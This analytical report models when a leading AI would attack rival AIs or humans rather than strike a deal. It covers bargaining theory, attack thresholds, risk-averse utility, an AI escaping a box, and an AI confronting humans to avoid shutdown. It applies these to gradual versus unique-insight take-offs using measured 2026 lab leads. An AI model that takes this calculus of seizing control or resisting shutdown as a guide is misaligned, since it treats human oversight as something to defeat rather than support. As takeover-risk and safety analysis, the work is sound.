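# When a leading AI has reason to fight rather than cooperate: gradual and unique-insight take-off compared

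## What makes an AI's lead decisive or only weakly decisive

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it will last and how many projects will go through it at the same time. Both questions affect whether the most capable AI at any point in a take-off has reason to attack its rivals or make a deal with them. Those rivals may be other AIs or humans, and their goals may differ from its own. An AI that can beat all of them with few losses has little reason to bargain. One that is merely the strongest could start a war and lose it, or win but lose more in the fighting than it would have given up in any deal.

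A take-off usually comes from a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which going from an AI that automates coding to one that outdoes top human experts takes 18 months at full speed. By the end of that period, research runs ten times as fast as at the start for the same computing power. The paper uses these figures, which are one group's judgments, as a worked example, not as estimates.

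A gradual take-off consists of many small advances that several projects make at about the same time, though it may still be quick. A unique-insight take-off is fast and starts when a single project finds an idea its rivals lack and cannot soon copy.

### Complete domination, and leads that fall short of it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other assets large enough to achieve complete world domination. An actor with such a lead could set up a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. This outcome would be unipolar, with one AI in control. In a multipolar outcome, several AIs keep enough power to matter. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) sets a stricter test for the multipolar case, requiring that no AI be able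 to destroy or control another.

How large a lead must be to be decisive depends on how advanced the rivals are. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find it plausible that a very advanced AI would have a decisive advantage over competitors using today's systems but not over competitors only slightly behind. They write that people who want their country to race seem to imagine an AI that would defeat even the slightly weaker competitors. Wu explains why such competitors could resist. They need only the means to stop someone else from taking over the world, which usually take less time to build than the means to take it over.

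This report uses "weakly decisive lead" for the middle condition, in which one AI is the strongest but cannot defeat all others without unacceptable losses or risk. The phrase has no settled use in the literature, and this definition is new.

The last few words of that definition matter most. Rodriguez, summarising a podcast interview on AI and nuclear deterrence, gives the example of a country whose AI lets it build a first strike that is 95 percent effective. If the target had, for illustration, 400 warheads, 20 would survive, enough to destroy 20 cities. The attacker also could not rehearse on the real target, so it could not be confident beforehand that the strike would be 95 percent effective.

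Whether the American lead in nuclear weapons after 1945 was decisive is disputed. In Grace's online reading group (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities at once and replenishing its stock while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. Wu likewise judges the gap too small for dominance. This seems the better reading for the first years, when the stockpile was tiny and bombers had to get through air defences. Pimpale adds in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that several hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive attack (one that a side makes now because it expects to be relatively weaker later), but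 President Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll, and the United States did not attack even though it was the strongest power in the world.

Bostrom separates having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale includes plausible political will in the definition, because an actor can hardly become dominant through a weapon it would never use. A terrorist group might use a pathogen that kills 99 percent of humanity, for example, but a democracy could not. The definition of a weakly decisive lead is closer to Pimpale's. If an AI could dominate the world, but only with consequences it would not accept, its lead is decisive in Bostrom's sense but only weakly decisive under this definition. This is awkward, but it seems tolerable when the aim is to predict whether the leader attacks. It also means that two AIs with identical leads can be classified differently. As another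 member of Grace's group observed, the United States would probably have refused an even gamble between world hegemony and its own destruction, while an AI with no aversion to risk might take it.

Two existing terms are similar but mean different things. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) defines a "major strategic advantage" as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". This is a threshold of harm, so an AI in third place might meet it. A report from the research organisation RAND uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean an early lead that has become self-reinforcing because AI capability, its use in the economy and the reinvested proceeds strengthen one another. A summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, warns that a follower can catch up in capability and still fall behind in economic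 outcomes.

### How fast, and how concentrated

Arguments about take-off often conflate how fast AI improves with how concentrated the improvement is. The vocabulary encourages this by using the same terms for both. The abstract of *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), for example, describes "fast takeoff" as a breakthrough within a small group and "slow takeoff" as a continuous acceleration across the broader economy or a large firm. By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a scheme by Chessen and Chowdhury that lists take-off speed and the centralisation of ownership as separate dimensions. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) likewise distinguishes individual from collective take-offs.

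How fast AI takes off and whether one project ends up far ahead are separate questions, and every combination of answers has a defender. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thought that a self-improving AI might take off in days or even hours, leaving everyone else behind. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects a gradual take-off. He thinks somebody will build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI first, and that version will already transform the world. Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, quotes his test for a gradual take-off, which is that world output will complete a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. Christiano still gives a fast take-off about one chance in three. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, grants that take-off will be gradual but argues that one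 project could end up far ahead anyway. The economist Robin Hanson expects fast growth without a dominant project. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), he foresees a world economy that doubles every few months, compared with every fifteen years now, in which each AI venture remains a small part.

| | Many projects share the improvement | One project gets far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Ramp over years** | Christiano: weaker versions come first and change the world before the strongest arrive | Kokotajlo: same ramp, but a 30 percent or greater chance that one project could take over |
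| **Very fast growth** | Hanson: output doubles every few months, and no venture is large relative to the world | Yudkowsky: one AI improves itself within days or hours |

Hanson's cell is the least certain. His transition to the new growth rate takes about a decade, which is no faster than Christiano's ramp, although the economy grows very fast afterward. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists "no" for both men on whether one project gets massively ahead, and its notes express some confusion about how their scenarios differ. The right-hand column matters more for the decision to attack. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo both describe a leader that might not need a deal, though they disagree about nearly everything that happens before that point.

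A third variable is the speed of diffusion, meaning how quickly a capability spreads into actual use. Sarma and colleagues separate this from the speed of capability gains. An AI can be far ahead inside a data centre while the factories and armies outside it have hardly changed.

### Who might fight, and what a deal would consist of

In most writing on AI races, the players are states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add the AI itself. They argue that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among nations with a hierarchy, but that an AI that escapes human control might take the top place for itself. Conflict could therefore arise between AIs, between an AI and humans, or between the companies or states behind each AI. If an AI reliably obeys its makers, what counts as an acceptable loss depends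 on their goals; otherwise it depends on the AI's own goals.

Two AIs could cooperate by trading, for example computing power for a research method, or by dividing resources, with each taking an agreed share and leaving the rest alone. They could go further and merge by building a common successor that pursues both sets of goals. The most limited form of cooperation is restraint, in which each side refrains from attacking or from some dangerous kind of development. An AI that fights may not be seeking conquest. Sotala notes that an AI that turns on its creators may only want to act freely and to defeat takeover attempts by more powerful AIs. Such an AI could be a natural ally for humans against the leader.

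Humans have something to trade as long as AIs need them. Wu points out that AI systems depend on human maintenance and large amounts of energy, though this dependence may fade. AIs and humans might divide resources in the way Hanson describes. In his picture, managers of today's organisations already skim off a share, and AIs that took two or four times as much would still leave humans with a rich and growing future. Merger has no close equivalent here. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the nearest proposal in a 2007 talk, transcribed by a member of Grace's group, in which AIs and humans live under a shared constitution and AIs police other AIs because humans are too slow to do it. Restraint would mean that the AI leaves human institutions standing and humans do not delete the AI.

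For states and companies, restraint usually means a pause in development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states and sorts their situation into four "strategic worlds" by the gap in capability and the risk of catastrophe. In one of them, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that if it pauses, the other will race to a risky victory. Rendall and colleagues think AI could ease this problem by helping to monitor arms control agreements and letting countries make binding commitments, but could also worsen it by making the balance of power harder to judge and governments quicker to use force.

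States can also merge their projects, and this kind of cooperation can become a form of domination. Pimpale gives the example of a treaty for a "CERN for AI", a joint laboratory modelled on the European physics centre, with strong punishments for countries that defect. The leadership of the joint project would have a decisive strategic advantage without any fighting. Kokotajlo similarly remarks that a successful coalition is in effect just another project. The question of what to count as one party also comes up in economics. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* notes that the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow a trading bloc of all other countries.

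### A leader and a follower three months apart

Suppose that two companies in rival states each run an advanced AI. The leader is the most capable AI in the world, and the follower is the second most capable. The follower's lag, the time it needs to reach the leader's present capability, is three months. Each AI has goals that the other does not share, and humans still own the chip factories, power stations and arsenals. Three months is a fairly short lag, since the lead over the rival in the AI Futures Project's scenario is worth about a year of delay. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the analyst Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of only months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid.

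How much a three-month lead matters depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability grows exponentially and doubles every $d$ months, a lag of $L$ months makes the leader $2^{L/d}$ times as capable as the follower. With a doubling time of twelve months (again an illustration), a three-month lead makes the leader $2^{3/12} \approx 1.19$ times as capable. With a doubling time of one month, the same lead makes it $2^{3} = 8$ times as capable. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all result more likely. In the gradual version of the example, the follower is making much the same small advances and will probably stay about three months behind. In the unique-insight version, the leader has an idea that the follower lacks, and may be far ahead by the time the follower reaches the leader's current level.

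Even an eightfold lead does not translate directly into a probability of winning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a self-sustaining acceleration likelier in narrow fields than in all fields at once in the near term, with breakthroughs in mathematics or computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier domains. War is among the messiest domains, so an AI could be far ahead in those narrow fields without being much better at fighting.

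The assessment therefore starts with the attack threshold, the chance of victory above which attacking has a higher expected value than cooperating. It then estimates the lead separately for gradual and unique-insight take-off, and converts each estimate into a chance of victory with a contest success function, a formula based on the two sides' relative strength. If that chance is below the threshold, the leader should prefer a deal, provided the deal would hold once one side has both the power and the incentive to break it. The assessment then adds further rivals, and finally compares the prediction with how AI models behave in conflict games.

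## Calculating when attack pays better than a deal

An AI deciding whether to attack has three outcomes to value. It may attack and win, attack and fail, or leave its rival alone and take whatever peace offers. Let $V$ be the value it puts on winning, after subtracting what the war costs it, $L$ the value of a failed attack, and $C$ the value of cooperating. (In the last section $L$ stood for the lag. Here it does not.) If the chance of victory is $p$, an attack is worth $pV + (1-p)L$ on average. Attack pays when this exceeds $C$, and rearranging gives the attack threshold:

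$$p > \frac{C-L}{V-L}$$

Suppose victory is worth 100 and a failed attack 0. If cooperation is worth 30, the threshold is 30/100, or 0.3; if it is worth 80, the threshold is 0.8. A leader with a 60 percent chance of victory attacks in the first case and takes the deal in the second. If cooperation is worth as much as victory, the threshold reaches 1, and no lead is large enough to justify an attack.

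The threshold also depends on how bad failure would be for the AI. If cooperation is still worth 30 but a failed attack is worth −50, perhaps because the survivors retaliate, the threshold rises from 0.3 to 80/150, or about 0.53. It falls to zero if the AI expects cooperating to leave it no better off than losing. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes the present position of misaligned AIs (those with goals their developers did not intend) in similar terms. An AI that openly pursued such a goal while still under human control would soon be modified or shut down, so it has little to lose by rebelling.

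### The price of an AI's cooperation

Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI reason to acquire resources. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that this much less readily implies that an AI with alien goals will fight humans for resources if it might win but cannot be confident of winning. A lower chance of success makes a takeover less likely both because an attempt is more likely to fail and because the AI has less motive to make one.

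The second effect can be strong. Suppose an AI has a threshold of 0.5 (again an illustration) and better defences cut its chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.4. The risk of a successful takeover then falls from 60 percent to zero, rather than by a third, because the AI no longer tries, provided it judges its chances correctly. The argument does not hold for an AI that is nearly certain to win, and it requires $C$ to be worth something. Shulman's two suggestions address that second condition. Developers could build systems whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy, and humans could make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

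Anna Salamon's 2011 talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, based mostly on Shulman's work, describes an AI stuck in a box that can either try to escape or stay put and accept a reward from humans. The AI estimates that an escape attempt has an 80 percent chance of ending in control of the universe and a 20 percent chance of ending in its capture and shutdown. It would much rather have the universe than the reward, but the reward is more certain.

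How much the AI must be offered to cooperate depends on how its utility rises with resources. Suppose the whole universe is 100 units. If the AI's utility is linear, each unit is worth as much as the last. The escape attempt is then worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, so the AI cooperates only if offered more than 80 units. If its utility is the square root of resources, each extra unit adds less than the one before. The universe is then worth √100 = 10, and the escape attempt is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Since √64 is also 8, the AI cooperates if offered more than 64 units.

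The payment an AI would accept could fall far below 64 percent of the universe if its utility levelled off completely. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs towards the utility function $u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$, where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ sets how averse to risk it is. Utility never exceeds 1, however large the prize. With $\alpha = 0.01$, an AI that has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, and thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that humans will pay what they promise, would cooperate for about 394 dollars. Even an AI 10,000 times less averse to risk would cooperate for 3.94 million dollars. An AI with linear utility and the same chance of takeover would want more than half the universe.

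If $q$ is the chance that the AI gets paid, and if both a failed rebellion and a broken promise leave it with nothing, the lowest acceptable offer works out at

$$x = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{q}{q-p}$$

The price depends heavily on the gap between $q$ and $p$. At $p = 0.5$, raising $q$ from 0.51 to 1 cuts the price from 394 dollars to about 70 dollars. As $q$ falls towards $p$, the price grows without limit, and if $q$ is below $p$, no offer works.

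This last result does not depend on the shape of the utility function. An AI that could seize everything with probability $p$ will not prefer a promise, even of everything, if it thinks the chance of the promise being kept is lower than $p$. Salamon makes the same point when she describes a middle range of AI power in which trade is possible. Much weaker AIs pose no threat, and much stronger ones are more likely to escape than humans are to keep their word. In her example, if the AI puts the chance of payment at 90 percent, the least the linear AI will accept rises from 80 units to about 89, and the least the square-root AI will accept rises from 64 to 79. Salamon adds that small promises are easier to believe because humans can keep them quickly. A risk-averse AI is therefore easier to make a deal with, because it needs less and has better reason to expect to get it.

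Shulman argues in the talk abstract *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that all but a narrow class of utility functions lead to risk aversion about resources. Salamon illustrates this with AIs that want copies of some genome, up to a limit. If the limit is low, a guaranteed trillionth of the universe is enough, so the AI has no reason to gamble. If the limit is about what the universe can hold, the AI prefers a 10 percent chance of getting the whole universe to that guaranteed trillionth. If the limit is far higher, the AI might bet on a tiny chance that undiscovered physics opens up far greater resources. But doubling its territory would not double its ability to run the necessary experiments, so this AI too might be fairly cautious.

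"Narrow class" seems too confident. The exceptions include the standard example of a misaligned AI, one that wants as much of something as the available matter allows. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to be cautious because it does not count on caution arising by itself. But nobody can train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so caution learned on small gambles would have to carry over to an enormous one. The early experiments that the paper cites found that it carried over substantially but imperfectly.

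### The follower can improve its offer

So far $C$ has been fixed, as if the leader could only accept or reject a single offer. But a follower that expects to lose a war would rather concede a lot than fight, so its best offer should improve as the leader grows stronger.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used a bargaining model to explain why rational states ever fight when both know war is costly. In the model, a leader, A, and a follower, B, divide something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability $p$, and the war costs them $c_A$ and $c_B$. War is therefore worth $p - c_A$ to the leader and $1 - p - c_B$ to the follower. The leader accepts any share above $p - c_A$. The follower will let the leader have any share below $p + c_B$, since it then keeps more than war would bring. The shares in between form the bargaining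 range, whose width is the sum of both sides' costs, $c_A + c_B$.

In Fearon's example, two players divide 100 dollars, or each can pay 20 dollars to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth an expected 30 dollars to each, so both do better with any split from 31–69 to 69–31. The model measures the costs of war relative to the stakes, so even a war that does little damage counts as costly if the winner gains little.

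If the sides are unequal, with $p = 0.9$ and costs of 0.1 each, war is worth 0.8 to the leader and nothing to the follower. Any deal that gives the leader between 80 and 100 percent is better for both than war. The table compares this case with two smaller leads at the same costs. All the figures are illustrative.

| Leader's chance of victory | Value of war to leader | Value of war to follower | Leader's share under a deal | Follower's share under a deal |
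|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 0.2 |

The range is 0.2 wide in every row and moves up as the lead grows. A large lead reduces the follower's share, but it does not by itself make a deal irrational for the leader.

The leader cannot take more than everything, so above $p = 0.9$ the range in this example starts to narrow. When victory is certain, it runs from 0.9 to 1, and its width is just what the leader would lose by fighting, which is the follower's only remaining protection. By then the follower would rather surrender than fight, and the harm a war would do to it no longer affects the range.

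The attack threshold agrees with the bargaining model once the formula includes the offer. Winning is worth $1 - c_A$, losing is worth $-c_A$, and cooperating is worth the offered share $x$, so attacking is better when the chance of winning exceeds $x + c_A$. If $c_A = 0.1$, an offer of 0.3 puts the threshold at 0.4, and a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning attacks. An offer of 0.85 puts it at 0.95, and the same leader accepts. A forecast that the leader will attack because its chances are good is therefore incomplete without an estimate of the best offer it could get. Fearon criticizes a family of theories in his field for the same omission. They show that a war could have positive expected value for both sides, but that doesn't explain the war, because some deal may be better still for both.

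Risk aversion further widens the range of deals both sides would accept. Suppose that war costs nothing but both sides have square-root utility. At $p = 0.9$, the leader accepts anything above 0.81, since √0.81 = 0.9, and the follower accepts anything above 0.01. Fearon's result requires both sides to be risk-averse or risk-neutral. He compares a head of state who likes risk to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have been like that, with Hitler as a possible exception. There is less reason to be confident that AIs don't like risk, because no process of political survival has filtered their attitudes to it.

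### What closes the bargaining range

Peace can also produce gains that war would prevent, such as those from trade. Let $g$ be their value. The two sides then have $1 + g$ to divide if they stay at peace, and the bargaining range becomes $c_A + c_B + g$ wide. A deal can still fail if war would destroy almost nothing and trade has no value, because the two sides then have almost nothing to gain by avoiding war. It can also fail if the stakes are impossible to divide, if the two sides disagree about who would win, or if they have no way to enforce the terms.

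In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to humans and AIs with roughly human-level power. He leaves out far stronger systems because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power becomes extreme. He compares that case to humans stepping on anthills, which nobody would analyse as a failure of negotiation.

If the leader has a 99 percent chance of victory and each side would lose 0.001 by fighting (again, illustrative numbers), the leader accepts any share above 0.989 and the follower concedes up to 0.991. This range is so narrow that a deal improves the leader's position by at most 0.002. A 0.3 percent chance that the follower will someday cheat and take everything would outweigh that gain, and so would the effort of monitoring the follower to prevent it.

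A leader that is very likely to win can still suffer heavy losses. The first strike in the last section destroyed 95 percent of the enemy's warheads but still left 20 cities exposed. In Goldstein's version of the model, war also destroys a fraction $d$ of whatever the sides are fighting over, and the winner gets the rest. Both sides then prefer a deal to war if the leader's share is between $p(1-d)$ and $1-(1-p)(1-d)$, a range that is always $d$ wide. (The paper misprints the upper limit as $(1-p)(1-d)$, which is the value of war to the follower.) If $p = 0.9$ and war destroys a fifth of the total, the leader should settle for anything above 72 percent. Even a leader certain of victory would accept 81 percent, because war would leave it with only 80 percent.

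This matters for a leader that depends on other people's chip factories and power stations. A new idea that let it take over those facilities through their software might bring the destruction, $d$, close to zero. An idea that only made it better at bombing them would raise $p$ but leave $d$ unchanged, and the leader would still have good reason to bargain.

**Gains from trade.** In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed making peace worth more by letting AIs make contracts and hold property. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and an AI each decide whether to attack. With illustrative payoffs, both sides get 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each. An AI that can sell its work,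 keep the proceeds and go to court over a broken contract has something to lose in a war, so these rights raise $C$ in the notation used here.

They would have to raise the value of peace a long way, to more than 5,000 for each side, before neither side wanted to attack a peaceful partner. Attacking would still be the best response to an attack, since 1,000 is better than nothing, so mutual suspicion could start a war despite trade. Goldstein returns to the proposal in his paper on war and cites the old claim that trading partners are less likely to fight each other.

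The main objection is that a far stronger AI gains little from trade. Salib and Goldstein limit their model to AIs of moderate power, which humans have some chance of defeating. An AI that can do everything humans do, faster and at lower cost, has less and less to buy from them. By the principle of comparative advantage, it would still gain by leaving some tasks to others, even if it were better at all of them. But that only makes trade better than no trade, and the leader could also choose conquest, which would give it the land, energy and chips that its trading partner now uses. If it could produce more with those resources than the partner sells it, trade would not deter it from attacking. The proposal therefore looks strongest for an AI that still needs human labour and institutions, and would do least in a unique-insight take-off that quickly ends this dependence.

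The same test applies between two AIs. A follower three months behind the leader on the same path probably has little to sell except extra capacity. If the follower has specialised in something else, the leader might gain more by trading with it than by conquering it.

**Indivisible stakes.** Some prizes seem impossible to share. Fearon's example is the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian war. No one would have proposed that the two candidates take turns as king. He thinks true indivisibility is rare, because the sides can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on another issue. Princes used to buy and sell provinces, and Mafia families have used lotteries to hand out construction contracts without a war.

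Two AIs that both wanted sole control of the future could also hold a lottery for it instead of fighting. In the example with $p = 0.9$, where each side loses 0.1 by fighting, a lottery that gives the leader a 90 percent chance of everything is worth 0.9 to it, while war is worth only 0.8. The follower also gains, since a 10 percent chance of everything is better than a war worth nothing to it. However, the loser has to accept the result, and a leader that lost the draw would still be the stronger party and could fight anyway.

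**Disagreement about strength.** The bargaining range also disappears if each side is too optimistic. Suppose both players in Fearon's 100-dollar game are certain they would win. Each then values fighting at 80 dollars, and no split can give both of them that much. A deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of the leader's chance of winning differ by less than the combined costs of war. Suppose the leader puts its chance at 0.9, the follower puts it at 0.65, and war would cost each side 0.1. The leader then insists on more than 0.8, and the follower refuses to give up more than 0.75, so they can't reach a deal even though both are willing to compromise.

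Fearon points out that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement must come from something that one side knows and the other does not. They could resolve it by sharing what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, or by hiding a capability that would lose its value if the enemy could prepare for it.

Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually bad between humans and AIs. Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. Humans and AIs may also weigh the same evidence differently. Humans who think of AIs as docile tools may put their own chance of victory at 1 and not realize there is anyone to bargain with. Two AIs of similar design would avoid some of these difficulties because they would reason in similar ways.

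The kind of take-off probably also matters, because the follower can judge the leader's system from its own in a gradual take-off but not in a unique-insight one. In the second case, the leader could prove its strength by describing the new idea, but that would give away the source of its advantage. If it keeps quiet, the follower may bargain as though the gap were still small. A leader with a decisive advantage could therefore prefer a deal and still end up fighting, because it cannot safely prove how strong it is.

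An unenforceable deal that suits both sides today is useless if one of them will soon be able and willing to take more. This commitment problem needs separate treatment because it depends on how the balance of power changes.

### A formal model with nothing on offer

A recent model reaches a much bleaker conclusion than Fearon's. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns a reward of 1 in every period it operates. In each period, humans shut it down for good with probability $s$. The AI values a reward one period away at $\gamma$ times a reward now, so a patient AI has a $\gamma$ close to 1. If it never confronts the humans, its expected total is $1/(1-\gamma(1-s))$. Alternatively, it can pay a single cost $K$ to seize control, after which it collects its reward forever in complete safety. That is worth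 $\gamma/(1-\gamma) - K$. Confrontation pays when $K$ is below

$$K^* = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-s)}$$

Fighting loses the AI one period's reward. For an AI with $\gamma = 0.99$ that faces a 1 percent risk of shutdown per period, safety after the fight is worth 99 and cooperation 50.25, so it will fight if its other losses are less than 48.75 periods' worth of reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a 10 percent risk, the limit is only about 3.7 periods. An AI with $\gamma = 0.5$ and a 50 percent risk would not fight even with no other losses, because it cares too little about later rewards to give up the current one.

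Saklakov then lets the humans respond by either trusting the AI or shutting it down first. He concludes that no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by confronting them, because the humans will see the danger and strike first. An AI that expects this has even more reason to move early. Peace can last only if the AI would be worse off fighting, which he represents for an aligned AI as an enormous $K$.

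The result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that a takeover always succeeds, which sets $p$ to 1, so the AI attacks whenever victory is worth more than cooperation. Suppose instead that a takeover can fail, that failure ends in shutdown, and that the AI loses $K$ whether or not it wins. The threshold for $p$ is then the value of cooperating plus $K$, divided by the value of safety. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 1 percent shutdown risk and $K = 1$, it is 51.25/99, or about 0.52. In Saklakov's model this AI attacks, but with a 40 percent chance of success it would cooperate.

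The second assumption is that nobody can make an offer. The humans can only trust the AI or strike first. They cannot pay it, give it rights or promise to shut it down less often, so the value of cooperation is fixed. Fearon's result depends on that value being able to change. Saklakov does suggest, when discussing groups of humans who distrust one another, that jointly monitored off-switches could help keep the risk of shutdown low. Under the modified formula, if humans could credibly cut that risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per period, cooperation would be worth about 91 to the AI, and the attack threshold would rise from 52 percent to 93 percent. A leader well ahead of its rivals might still clear that threshold, but one that is only somewhat ahead probably would not.

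## Estimating the lead in a gradual take-off

A leader can compare its chance of victory with the attack threshold only if it can roughly estimate its lead. In a gradual take-off, the lags between today's AI developers are a reasonable starting point, because no single discovery changes their order. Those lags are fairly easy to measure, at least for released models. It is harder to know how much of an advantage a lead of a few months would give once AI improves much faster than it does now, or whether the lead would stay the same length.

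### Measured leads in late 2026

Leads between the top AI laboratories are short, and the order can change within weeks. The research organisation Epoch AI measures models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave 169 points each to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 166 to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points are worth roughly two and a half months. A few weeks later Anthropic led alone. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November *Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is a little over four months of progress above the October leaders at the same rate. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, and it and Fable 5.2 were the two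 highest-scoring models when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both on Epoch's own office tasks.

The gap between countries is wider. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got similar results with its own tests. In April, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It then found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

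In July another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, and some observers thought China had caught up with America. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. That headline was too strong. The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined the model together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. By late November the worry was that Chinese models would fall behind, and Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that they might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls.

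Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best of them on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the first closed model to reach its score, Claude Fable 5.1, which did so 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months.

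Hacking ability is more directly relevant to an attack than a general score is, and open-weight models seem to lag somewhat further behind in it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older models on its own hacking exercises, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

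The three-month lag in the running example is near the bottom of the range for an American leader and a Chinese follower, but would be a fairly large gap between two American laboratories.

### Why public scores can misstate the lead

All these figures date a capability from a model's release, but laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A single model can also have two release dates, as Gemini 4 Argon did when it went to selected partners on September 30 and to the public on October 13.

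The distortion depends on how long each side waits:

$$\text{private lag} = \text{public lag} + \text{leader's delay} - \text{follower's delay}$$

Suppose a leader keeps its models back for four months before release and a follower keeps its models back for one. With a public lag of three months, the leader is then six months ahead. If the delays are swapped, the two are level. The private lag is the one that matters here, because unreleased models would be doing the research in a take-off, and an AI that attacked might well be one that no outsider had tested.

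The measured lag also depends on the date, because releases are intermittent. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days only because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since, and the next good release would cut it immediately. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, lists three ways to handle this: counting back to the nearest frontier model above the follower's score, counting back to the nearest one below it, or fitting a smooth curve to each side and comparing the curves. The first method underestimates the lag, since the frontier would have passed the follower's score some time before that model came out, and the second overestimates it. Raschka uses the first. scaling01 prefers the curves, which also seem best for forecasting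 a gradual take-off, though they would smooth away the kind of sudden jump that a unique insight might produce.

The estimated lead also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks and finds open-weight models four to six months behind on those with public questions but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions, probably because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. If followers do this more than leaders, public scores understate the lead. The leader can also differ by field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model a record score in mathematics but puts it three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The software engineering result is probably more relevant to a take-off that runs on AI research.

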